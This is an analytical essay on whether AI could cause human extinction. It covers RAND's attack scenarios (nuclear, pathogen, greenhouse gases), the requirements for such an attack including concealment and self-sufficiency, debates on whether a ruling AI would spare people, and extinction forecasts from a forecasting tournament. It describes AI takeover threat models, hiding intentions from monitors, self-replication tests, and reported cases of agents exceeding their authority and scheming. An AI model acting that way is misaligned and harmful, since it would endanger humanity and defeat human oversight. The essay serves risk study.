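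In the article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In the report, according to The Sociable, the team said it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The report's wording seems better, since biologists still disagree about whether a pathogen could be both lethal and contagious enough to cause extinction.

The report also suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the population centres that survived. This would work only if the survivors lived in few enough places. If a disease killed 99% of humanity and the remaining 82 million people lived in groups of 1,000, there would be 82,000 groups, nearly seven times the number of warheads. The report's stronger argument for combined attacks is that a small population without a functioning society would be much more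 vulnerable to later threats, including natural disasters.

### Potent greenhouse gases

Vermeer does not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even to the poles. But some gases that industry can make in bulk trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. By weight, that is less than the plastic the world produces in a year and about 1% of the carbon dioxide it emits.

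The report calls this case "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Although the study has a reputation for scepticism, it found that one of the three methods would work if somebody carried it out. The team was less sure why the attacker would need AI.

The release would be very hard to hide. Scientists continuously measure industrial gases in the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An attacker who released 300 million tonnes evenly over 30 years would emit 10 million tonnes a year, more than 700 times that increase. However, the increase had begun around 2012, about six years before scientists reported it.

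RAND therefore says that the AI would have to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. An AI might mislead people for a while about why the planet was warming, but it could hardly hide the warming itself. The planet would not reach its full temperature at once, because the upper ocean takes decades to adjust and the deep ocean takes centuries or longer. Governments would have some time to shut down the factories and look for ways to cool the planet. If they failed, the last survivors would need sealed, cooled shelters that could support them for centuries, and nobody has built one.

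### Four things the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and a way to keep operating without human upkeep. The details of the last three vary from case to case.

| Requirement | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Greenhouse gases |
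|---|---|---|---|
| Control of physical systems | Influence over launch decisions | Laboratories and a means of spreading the disease | Chemical factories, for years |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until the launch | Until the disease has spread | Throughout production, and while the planet warms |
| Operating without people | To reach survivors | To reach survivors | Perhaps unnecessary once enough gas is in the air |

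The final entry departs from RAND's view that all four requirements apply in every case. Vermeer argues that an AI would have to take further action after society began to collapse. That makes sense for a pandemic, but a gas that lasts for centuries would keep heating the planet even if the AI no longer existed.

**An extinction objective.** Nobody has shown that a current AI system has the goal of killing everyone, and Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. But a person could give a system that goal. In April 2023 an anonymous user told an agent program built on GPT-4 to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing. Developers train models to refuse such requests, although users can undo much of this training in models they can download and modify. Vermeer thinks someone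 could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

**Control of physical systems.** The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this. Robots are a more general route into the physical world. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a hostile AI might take over large numbers of drones, self-driving vehicles and household robots by exploiting a shared weakness. One of their worst examples is an attack on two Californian ports, in an area where about a million people (about 0.01% of humanity) live or work. They say developers have many problems to solve before general-purpose robots become practical, and in September 2025 they described the market for humanoid robots as "still nascent".

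During 2026, AI agents from more than one developer exceeded their authority and broke into other organisations' computer systems. But breaking into a company's network is much easier than running a chemical factory for years without the staff noticing.

**Persuasion and concealment.** In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. A donation is a small, harmless favour, but an extinction plot would need thousands of people to help for a long time. They might not need to know what they were helping with. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed over 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know its purpose, although Soviet spies still found out.

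Vermeer acknowledges that developers have observed a capacity for scheming and deception in their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless judged that current systems could not cause a loss of human control, according to Axios. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, before the release of several more capable models and before most of the year's known break-ins.

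**Operating without people.** *RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers and keep the copies running. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. It could rent computing power, for example, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. Newer models would probably do better, but even a model that passed every test would still depend on people to power and repair the machines it runs on.

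Meeting one requirement can make others easier to meet. An AI very good at persuasion could recruit people to give it access to factories, and with enough factories it could build machines to maintain itself. Estimating a low probability for each requirement and multiplying them together would therefore underestimate the danger. The objective of killing everyone is an exception, because an AI could gain all these abilities without having that objective.

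### An attack that destroys its own supply chain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replies that if everyone died, the AI would probably lose too. Its data centres need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. A few firms in different parts of the world dominate each stage. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers learn it from one another through practice, so rival companies have struggled to copy it.

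A sufficiently intelligent AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be confident of success without practising, and that people would notice it practising. It is hard to tell whether an AI is lying about its aims, but much easier to see that it has started making semiconductors or running an electricity grid. The AI could instead force or persuade the existing specialists to keep working, but it would then need the cooperation of people in many countries.

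People might help an AI past this obstacle for ordinary commercial reasons. Companies want robots that can run factories, repair power lines and make chips, because labour is expensive and sometimes scarce. If those robots worked, an AI could practise these tasks openly while customers paid for it. Vermeer and colleagues make the related point that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore essential services after an attack.

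One reader complained that AI Impacts never looked at the problem from the AI's side, and so missed obvious ways to reduce its dependence on people. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. A simple model gives an idea. If chips fail at random and last $L$ years on average, the time until only a share $f$ of them still work is

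$$t = L\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, 10% would still work after 14 years, 1% after 28 years and 0.1% after 41 years. An AI that could manage with a small part of the world's computing power might therefore have decades to learn to make replacements. The assumption of a constant rate favours the AI, because ageing chips tend to fail at around the same time. Power would be a more urgent problem, because most electricity grids would fail within days or weeks if nobody ran them. The AI would need to have arranged its own power supply and machines able to do repairs before the attack.

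The argument also depends on the AI wanting to survive. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would need to exist to pursue them, and that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. But an AI whose goal was human extinction would need to survive only until the last person died. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide is possible, since some humans commit it.

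An AI that depends on people and has goals beyond killing them has good reason to delay an attack. This dependence makes sudden extinction much less plausible today, but it won't protect people for long if they automate the supply chain themselves.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's objections

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It approved of examining what AI could do rather than what AI would want, but rejected the study's conclusions.

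The Observatory's first complaint is that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It says Vermeer's team in effect tried to predict the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves. A reader defended the study, arguing that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and asked the Observatory to name a method that RAND had missed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise argues that a superintelligent system would have to overcome many physical constraints.

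The lack of an example does little to support RAND's hypothesis, though the reader's request for one is fair, because nobody can check an unspecified method. Someone listing the means of mass killing in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, since physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. The study's findings apply to the three methods it examined and should not reassure anyone about methods that nobody has invented.

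The Observatory also argues that an AI would not need to begin by killing everyone. Conquerors usually take control by showing their strength and breaking the other side's ability to resist. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to do its work. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any period.

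This objection is much more damaging to RAND's four requirements. An AI that ruled openly would have less need to hide, and it could make people maintain its hardware until machines were ready to replace them. It would also have more time to reach isolated communities. RAND's analysis fits an AI with the harder task of killing people who are still free to fight back.

The best reply is that the Rotterdam example concerns only gaining control, which is a separate step from killing everybody. Armies surrender partly because they expect most of their people to live. If people believed the AI meant to kill them all, they would gain nothing by surrendering, so the AI would have to hide that aim until resistance was hopeless. Germany also had an army on the ground, while an AI would need human soldiers or a great many robots.

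The Observatory goes too far in saying that killing a population is easy once someone controls it. During the German occupation, the Nazis and their collaborators used detailed population registers to find Dutch Jews, and they murdered about 102,000 of 140,000. Roughly 28,000 Jews went into hiding, and more than half of them were never caught. Many survived because other people hid and fed them, and because the occupation ended after five years. If an AI turned against all of humanity, there would be no neighbours who weren't targets themselves to give shelter. The AI might also face no such deadline, and the Observatory suggests it could have billions of years.

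That assumes people could never regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over authority does not by itself remove every realistic way of taking it back. An AI might depend for decades on human workers, who could sabotage it, perhaps with help from rival AI systems. If none of this worked, the survival of remote communities would depend much less on the AI's abilities than on whether it had any reason to kill them.

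## Whether an AI in control would leave people alive

Suppose that misaligned AI systems have taken over and people cannot regain control. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes three ways in which people might then die:

- *Killing for power.* People can resist, so an AI may kill them to make its takeover more likely to succeed, or to keep its power afterwards.
- *Industrial growth.* An AI may build so much that the Earth becomes unlivable, which would be side-effect extinction.
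- *An aim to kill.* An AI may want people dead, or want to change them so much that they are no longer the same people.

An AI would have a reason to hunt for harmless survivors only if it aimed to kill people. But an AI whose industry ruined the planet could kill them without knowing they existed. RAND's four requirements include the objective of killing everyone, so they don't cover extinction as a side effect.

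Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely, but possible, that an AI would aim to kill people. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with odd preferences about them. He expects that an AI would probably settle on less specific preferences if it reflected on them. An AI might also harm people to threaten someone else who cared about them.

### Extinction through industrial growth

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all, people tend to die as a side effect. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* explains that living somewhere remote would not protect people because, unlike a nuclear explosion or a pandemic, an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the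 solar system. As it grew, it might cover the land with factories and data centres, heat the surface, block the sunlight or take the planet apart for materials.

Heat alone could be enough. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the whole planet, this is only 0.04 watts per square metre. By Goldblatt's figures, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and can lose at most about 282, so an extra 42 would bring it to the edge of a runaway greenhouse. Machines would have to release this many times as much heat as people do now:

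$$\frac{42 \times 5.1\times10^{14}}{2\times10^{13}} \approx 1{,}070$$

That is about ten doublings, which would take roughly 230 years if the economy grew by 3% a year, or ten years if it doubled every year. The calculation applies to heat from sources such as fusion or sunlight collected in space, but not to solar panels on the ground, which mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. The surface would become too hot for people long before the oceans evaporated.

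In the book's fictional scenario, as The Spectator summarises it, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and builds tiny self-copying machines. Solar cells darken the sky, crops fail, and the planet heats up until the oceans boil, killing anyone still alive. One reader of Soares's writing doubted that such machines are physically possible, but an AI could also overheat the planet by building enough ordinary factories and power stations.

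A refuge keeps people alive until a danger passes, but this danger would keep growing. Underground shelters would overheat more easily as the surroundings warmed. As with mirror bacteria, more refuges would help little, because one disaster could destroy them all. People might survive if they had already left the Earth. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider colonies on Mars, ships that keep moving away from the AIs, and settlements on planets that suit people but not machines, though nobody has built any of these.

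This kind of extinction requires an AI that wants to expand and meets no obstacle. Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, suggest that an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or might leave for space and ignore the Earth. Greenblatt agrees that some AIs might not want rapid growth, or might dislike change. But if several AIs shared power, one that wanted to expand would be enough to cause extinction, unless the others stopped it or agreed on limits.

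### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody uses anything like today's methods to build a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book, gives two main reasons. People are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

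Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that even if an AI could fully meet most of its goals, a single one without a limit would give it a use for everything that was left. A diver who runs out of air stops wanting more oxygen once there is enough, but most people's wish for a better life never runs out in this way. Even a goal as simple as keeping one car red could lead an AI to build ever stronger defences around the car. An AI that could mine asteroids could use the Earth as well.

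Soares gives two further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The first is that living things contain energy. He recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an AI would gain little from it. The second, more convincing reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman replied that a superintelligent society could assign several AI guards to every person, using few resources compared with those needed to feed that person.

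People often suggest that an AI would trade with humanity instead of killing it. Comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this result assumes both sides continue to exist. An AI gains by keeping people alive only if what they make is worth more to it than what it could make with their land and sunlight. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, for example, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

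The same essay estimates what the Earth's sunlight would cost an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. With $R$ as the Earth's radius and $d$ as its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the Earth intercepts this share of the Sun's output:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

For Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, the same share would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would need a reason to send a stranger $77, even though he can easily afford it. Readers of *The Sun is big* replied that Arnault has given millions to charity, and that people would be asking only to keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Both replies rely on Arnault having some concern for other people, so they don't help if the AI has none.

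### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if an AI had effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive, but he disagrees about how strong a reason it would need. He thinks that protecting people would delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. During any delay, some galaxies would move permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. Toby Ord estimates that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of the AI's reach.

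Greenblatt thinks even preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would use less, and keeping them only as digital copies of their minds would use less still, perhaps a trillionth. If an AI chose a shelter, only the people it took in would survive. A hidden community might then do worse than a city, because the AI could shelter only people it knew about.

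Training might leave an AI with some concern for people, which would give it a slight reason to spare them despite these drawbacks. One of Greenblatt's readers illustrated this with a scoring system. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for giving people a star to use as they wish, and gains 1,000 for keeping the star for its own use. It would not kill eight billion people to gain one star, but it would always keep a star rather than give it to them.

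An AI might also spare people because of what it could gain from others. It could meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might suspect that it was in a simulation run by somebody who would reward kindness. Or it might engage in *acausal trade*, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Greenblatt is unsure how these would work out, but notes that only a tiny fraction of the possible partners would have to care about human survival.

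A slight reason might still not save anyone. He lists three ways it could fail:

- *Impatience.* An AI that cared far more about this month than the next would find even a short delay expensive. Such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover, and would be more willing to make a deal with people.
- *Competition.* If several AIs were racing each other to expand, one that slowed down to protect people might lose a large part of its share.
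- *Error.* People and organisations almost never get round to their very smallest priorities, and an AI might not either.

Slight concern for people would also do little to stop an AI from killing them to win power, because it would be weighing their lives against the success of its takeover.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people at 85%, and the chance that such a reason would fail to protect them at about 20%. He lowers the 20% to 15% because some AIs might care much more. This gives a $0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 72\%$ chance that people are safe from industrial growth. He rounds the remaining 28% risk down to 25% because some AIs might not expand quickly.

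| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| Aim to kill | 8% | 4% |
| Killing for power | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for killing for power assume that industrial growth has not already ended the species. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so the expected share of people who die is

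$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85% figure. The reader who proposed the scoring system put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. He gave 1% to concern that survives from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens. If an AI without any concern kills everyone, as Greenblatt expects, a 10–15% chance of concern implies an 85–90% chance of extinction from industrial growth alone.

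This reader argued that it is very hard to make an AI care about people in a way that still protects them once it is far more intelligent, and that developers who could do so would probably have prevented the takeover. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount about people to spare them. But he thinks a tiny amount of care is as hard to create as complete care, just as running Windows 11 for one second a year would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

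In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's preferences would affect each other. People who love nature might still want to rid it of malaria mosquitoes, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to edit them. It might also carelessly grant somebody's wish for humanity to die, or decide that nematode worms counted as people and build a paradise for them. Some of these outcomes would leave people alive in conditions they would hate. Greenblatt would count drastically editing everybody without their consent as extinction.

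The argument about editing is a good reason to doubt that people would have a pleasant future, but a weaker reason to think nobody would survive, because staying alive requires much less than living well. The claim that care is all or nothing also looks too strong. European settlers took over continents and cared too little about the inhabitants to leave them their land, yet most settler governments did not try to kill them all. An AI might have similar partial concern for people. However, settlers belonged to the same species as the people they ruled and often needed their labour, so this comparison is weak support for a figure as high as 85%.

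### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt's figures allow for a substantial chance that an AI takeover would kill a large part of humanity and spare the rest. Another of his readers thinks this is unlikely, because an AI would usually kill either very few people or nearly all of them.

This reader argues that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were going to boil, and that either they would stop the AI early or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army protects civilians from massacre until it loses. The reader compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of impacts would kill half the passengers. The reader also expects a rogue AI to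 be less rational than Greenblatt assumes, since today's systems often misbehave by slipping into a confused or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

The comparison with airliners fits some routes to extinction better than others. Passengers on a plane all suffer the same crash, but a war or a pandemic affects a city and a remote atoll very differently. Many disasters short of extinction are therefore possible while an AI is still fighting for power. Once its industry is heating the whole planet, everyone is exposed to the same danger, as passengers on a plane are.

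The reader gives three probabilities for superintelligence:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

The reader then says that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. The three probabilities add up to 100%, but they cannot all describe takeovers. If about half of humanity dies in the middle case, the average over all three is $0.29 + 0.08 \times 0.5 = 33\%$. Dividing that by the combined probability of the two deadly outcomes gives

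$$\frac{0.33}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 89\%$$

The table covers every outcome of superintelligence, and the 89% follows if a takeover happens in exactly the cases where more than 1% of people die. That assumption leaves out takeovers that kill nobody, which Greenblatt includes. If a third of the 63% were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to about 57%, not far from Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from how the two count takeovers. The 29% also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a remnant of humanity kept alive in a zoo.

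### How people have treated other species

People already have great power over other animals and care about them to varying degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anybody wants them dead. Chimpanzees are threatened because people want the land and timber where they live, whereas the campaigns against smallpox and the Galápagos goats were meant to kill. Chimpanzees have survived so far partly because human industry has not yet covered their forests.

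Being useful protects a species only while nothing better is available. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Soares notes that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them. Cattle are still useful and number about 1.5 billion, but people have bred them to suit human needs, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. An AI that had a use for people might likewise breed them to suit its needs, or replace them once it had something better.

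Being valued by humans can greatly help a species survive. In the early 1980s, about 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Rangers, vets and tourists' money have since helped raise the total number of mountain gorillas to more than 1,000. This may be the most hopeful precedent for people if they lost control to AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar future in which AIs rule the Earth and leave people to live in a kind of wildlife refuge.

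These cases also allow a rough check on the claim that slight concern is enough. Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting nature in 2019, or about 0.15% of its income. That is more than a million times the billionth Greenblatt has in mind, and species are still dying out. But conservation is expensive for people because they have only one planet to live on. Deutz and colleagues estimated that halting the decline would cost around 1% of world income. If sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI would need far less goodwill than people need to save the chimpanzee.

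The possibility that an AI would mean to keep people alive but fail through error is harder to dismiss. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat weighing a few grams, lived on the island that had earlier lost its native rats. Scientists warned for years that it was disappearing and asked to breed it in captivity, a programme that would have cost Australia almost nothing. The government approved a rescue in July 2009. By then the team could find only one bat, which they failed to catch, and nobody has recorded the species since that August. Australia had enough goodwill and money to save the bat, but acted too late. A superintelligence would presumably be better organised, as Greenblatt suggests, but saving people would be a much smaller priority for it than the bat was for Australia.

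### Conflict between AIs

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, replied to Soares that billions of deaths after a takeover were about 50% likely rather than 99%. He estimates that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees many ways an AI could care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and knows of no good model of AI psychology that rules them all out.

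He thinks people are most likely to die because powerful AIs fight each other. Moving a few days faster would gain a society of AIs almost nothing, but it could decide which AI wins. An AI at war might therefore strip the Earth of resources even if it would have preferred to spare people. He also worries that weak AIs might have to carry out threats or kill people because they had no other way to control them. He considers both scenarios more likely than one in which an AI is indifferent to people and kills them for their resources. Soares expects any war between AIs to be short, because one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

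In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover, with 15% from systems that people build and 7% from later systems that those AIs build. He separately estimated a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day, and that only the 15% had much to do with his work.

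His 11% is half of his 22%, which matches his reply to Soares. The 11% is his estimate that "most humans" die, which would include a case where 4.2 billion people die and 4 billion live, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

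## Probability estimates for each cause

Few published estimates of the danger from AI give a separate figure for extinction, and even fewer come from people who assessed other causes in the same way. The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction separately for several causes. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figures therefore reflect what informed people believed then, and some of those beliefs now look wrong.

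### How the tournament worked

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports. The work had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
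3. The organisers combined these groups into mixed teams, which debated the questions again.
4. Each team read the arguments of another team, and its members made their final forecasts.

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that stand in for the long-run outcome. Organisers could not award prizes after an extinction, and they cannot wait until 2100 to confirm that none occurred.

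For distant questions the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will answer. In a simple version, a forecaster predicts that another group's median will be $r$, the median turns out to be $m$, and the forecaster's penalty is

$$(r - m)^2$$

If the two groups cannot confer, the best way for each person to predict the other group's answer is usually to think hard about the question itself. That gives people a reason to make an effort, and the organisers can work out the scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

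But the method rewards participants for agreeing, even when they are wrong. If both groups wrongly assume that AI will progress slowly, nobody is penalised. A participant with a good but unusual argument gains only if it persuades others, which may be one reason the organisers also rewarded persuasive written rationales.

### Catastrophe against extinction

The table gives median probabilities for events before 2100. It uses the tournament's definitions of catastrophe, in which at least 10% of people die within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people survive. The pathogen figures come from a one-off survey that the institute ran later.

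| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The last column accounts for the reversal. If extinction can happen only by way of a catastrophe, then

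$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{catastrophe}) = \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{catastrophe})}$$

This is the factor $e$ in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula. Comparing AI with nuclear war gives

$$\frac{0.38}{0.074} = \frac{2.13}{4} \times \frac{17.8\%}{1.85\%} \approx 0.53 \times 9.6 \approx 5.1$$

The superforecasters must therefore rank AI first because they think a catastrophe that kills 10% of people is more likely to go on to kill the rest if AI causes it. Taken literally, their figures imply that about one in six AI catastrophes of this kind would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and about one in 560 natural pandemics.

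The high ratio for AI fits the view that an agent can reach people whom other disasters miss, but forecasters could have had other reasons for it. They might expect a hostile AI either to fail early or to win completely, or expect industry to ruin the planet, without imagining any search for survivors. Even for AI, the superforecasters' ratio implies that more than four in five catastrophes would leave too many survivors to count as extinction under the tournament's definition.

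### How far to trust the ratios

Dividing one median by another doesn't give the median forecaster's ratio. Consider three people:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The group's median is 2% for catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction. Dividing one by the other gives a 5% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, but none of the three members gives that estimate, and two of them put the chance at 1%. Medians for separate causes also don't necessarily sum to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war and both kinds of pathogen.

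The smallest probabilities are also hard to estimate, because hardly anyone has practice in telling a 0.0018% chance (about 1 in 56,000) from a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the median for natural pathogens had been 1 in 10,000, the ratio would have been 1% instead of 0.2%, close to the figure for engineered pathogens. The gap between AI and nuclear war is more reliable, since closing it would take a tenfold error.

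An extinction also might not count as a catastrophe, since a slow decline in births could end the species without killing 10% of people in any five years. A catastrophe in 2095 that led to extinction in 2110 would count only as a catastrophe. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey, so participants gave them under different conditions from the figures for AI and nuclear war.

Only the superforecasters also seem to have given engineered pathogens a low ratio. The specialists' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, higher than the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe from one. For their ratio to be as low as 1.3%, the specialists would have had to put the probability of such a catastrophe at nearly 80%. The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was only 20%, which would imply a ratio of at least 5%. So people who study biological threats may see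 less of a contrast with AI than the table suggests.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the best-known set by one person that covers all the causes. They are probabilities of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which is a broader category than extinction.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Ord's figure is higher by a factor of |
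|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 330 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1.4 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | | |

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war includes wars after which survivors never rebuild, so his probability of extinction alone must be lower. It may be lower than the superforecasters' estimate, even though his overall figure looks close to theirs.

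The broader outcome could explain much of the gap on AI, because Ord would count a takeover that left everyone alive. It can hardly explain the gap on engineered pandemics, because 99.7% of the existential catastrophes he has in mind would have to leave survivors who never recovered, which is difficult to square with Rodriguez's work on recovery. Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even a third of his pandemic estimate, 1 in 90, would be more than a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. He and the superforecasters therefore do disagree about how dangerous engineered pandemics are.

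### How the AI forecasts have fared

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of its shorter-term questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. For example, the organisers asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

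The early olympiad result weakens any low estimate of AI risk that relied on slow progress. It weakens estimates that relied on the difficulty of reaching remote people less, because solving olympiad problems doesn't help an AI reach places like Tristan da Cunha. It also doesn't prove the experts right about extinction, since they too expected the olympiad result later than it came, and their forecast could have been closer for reasons unrelated to their fears.

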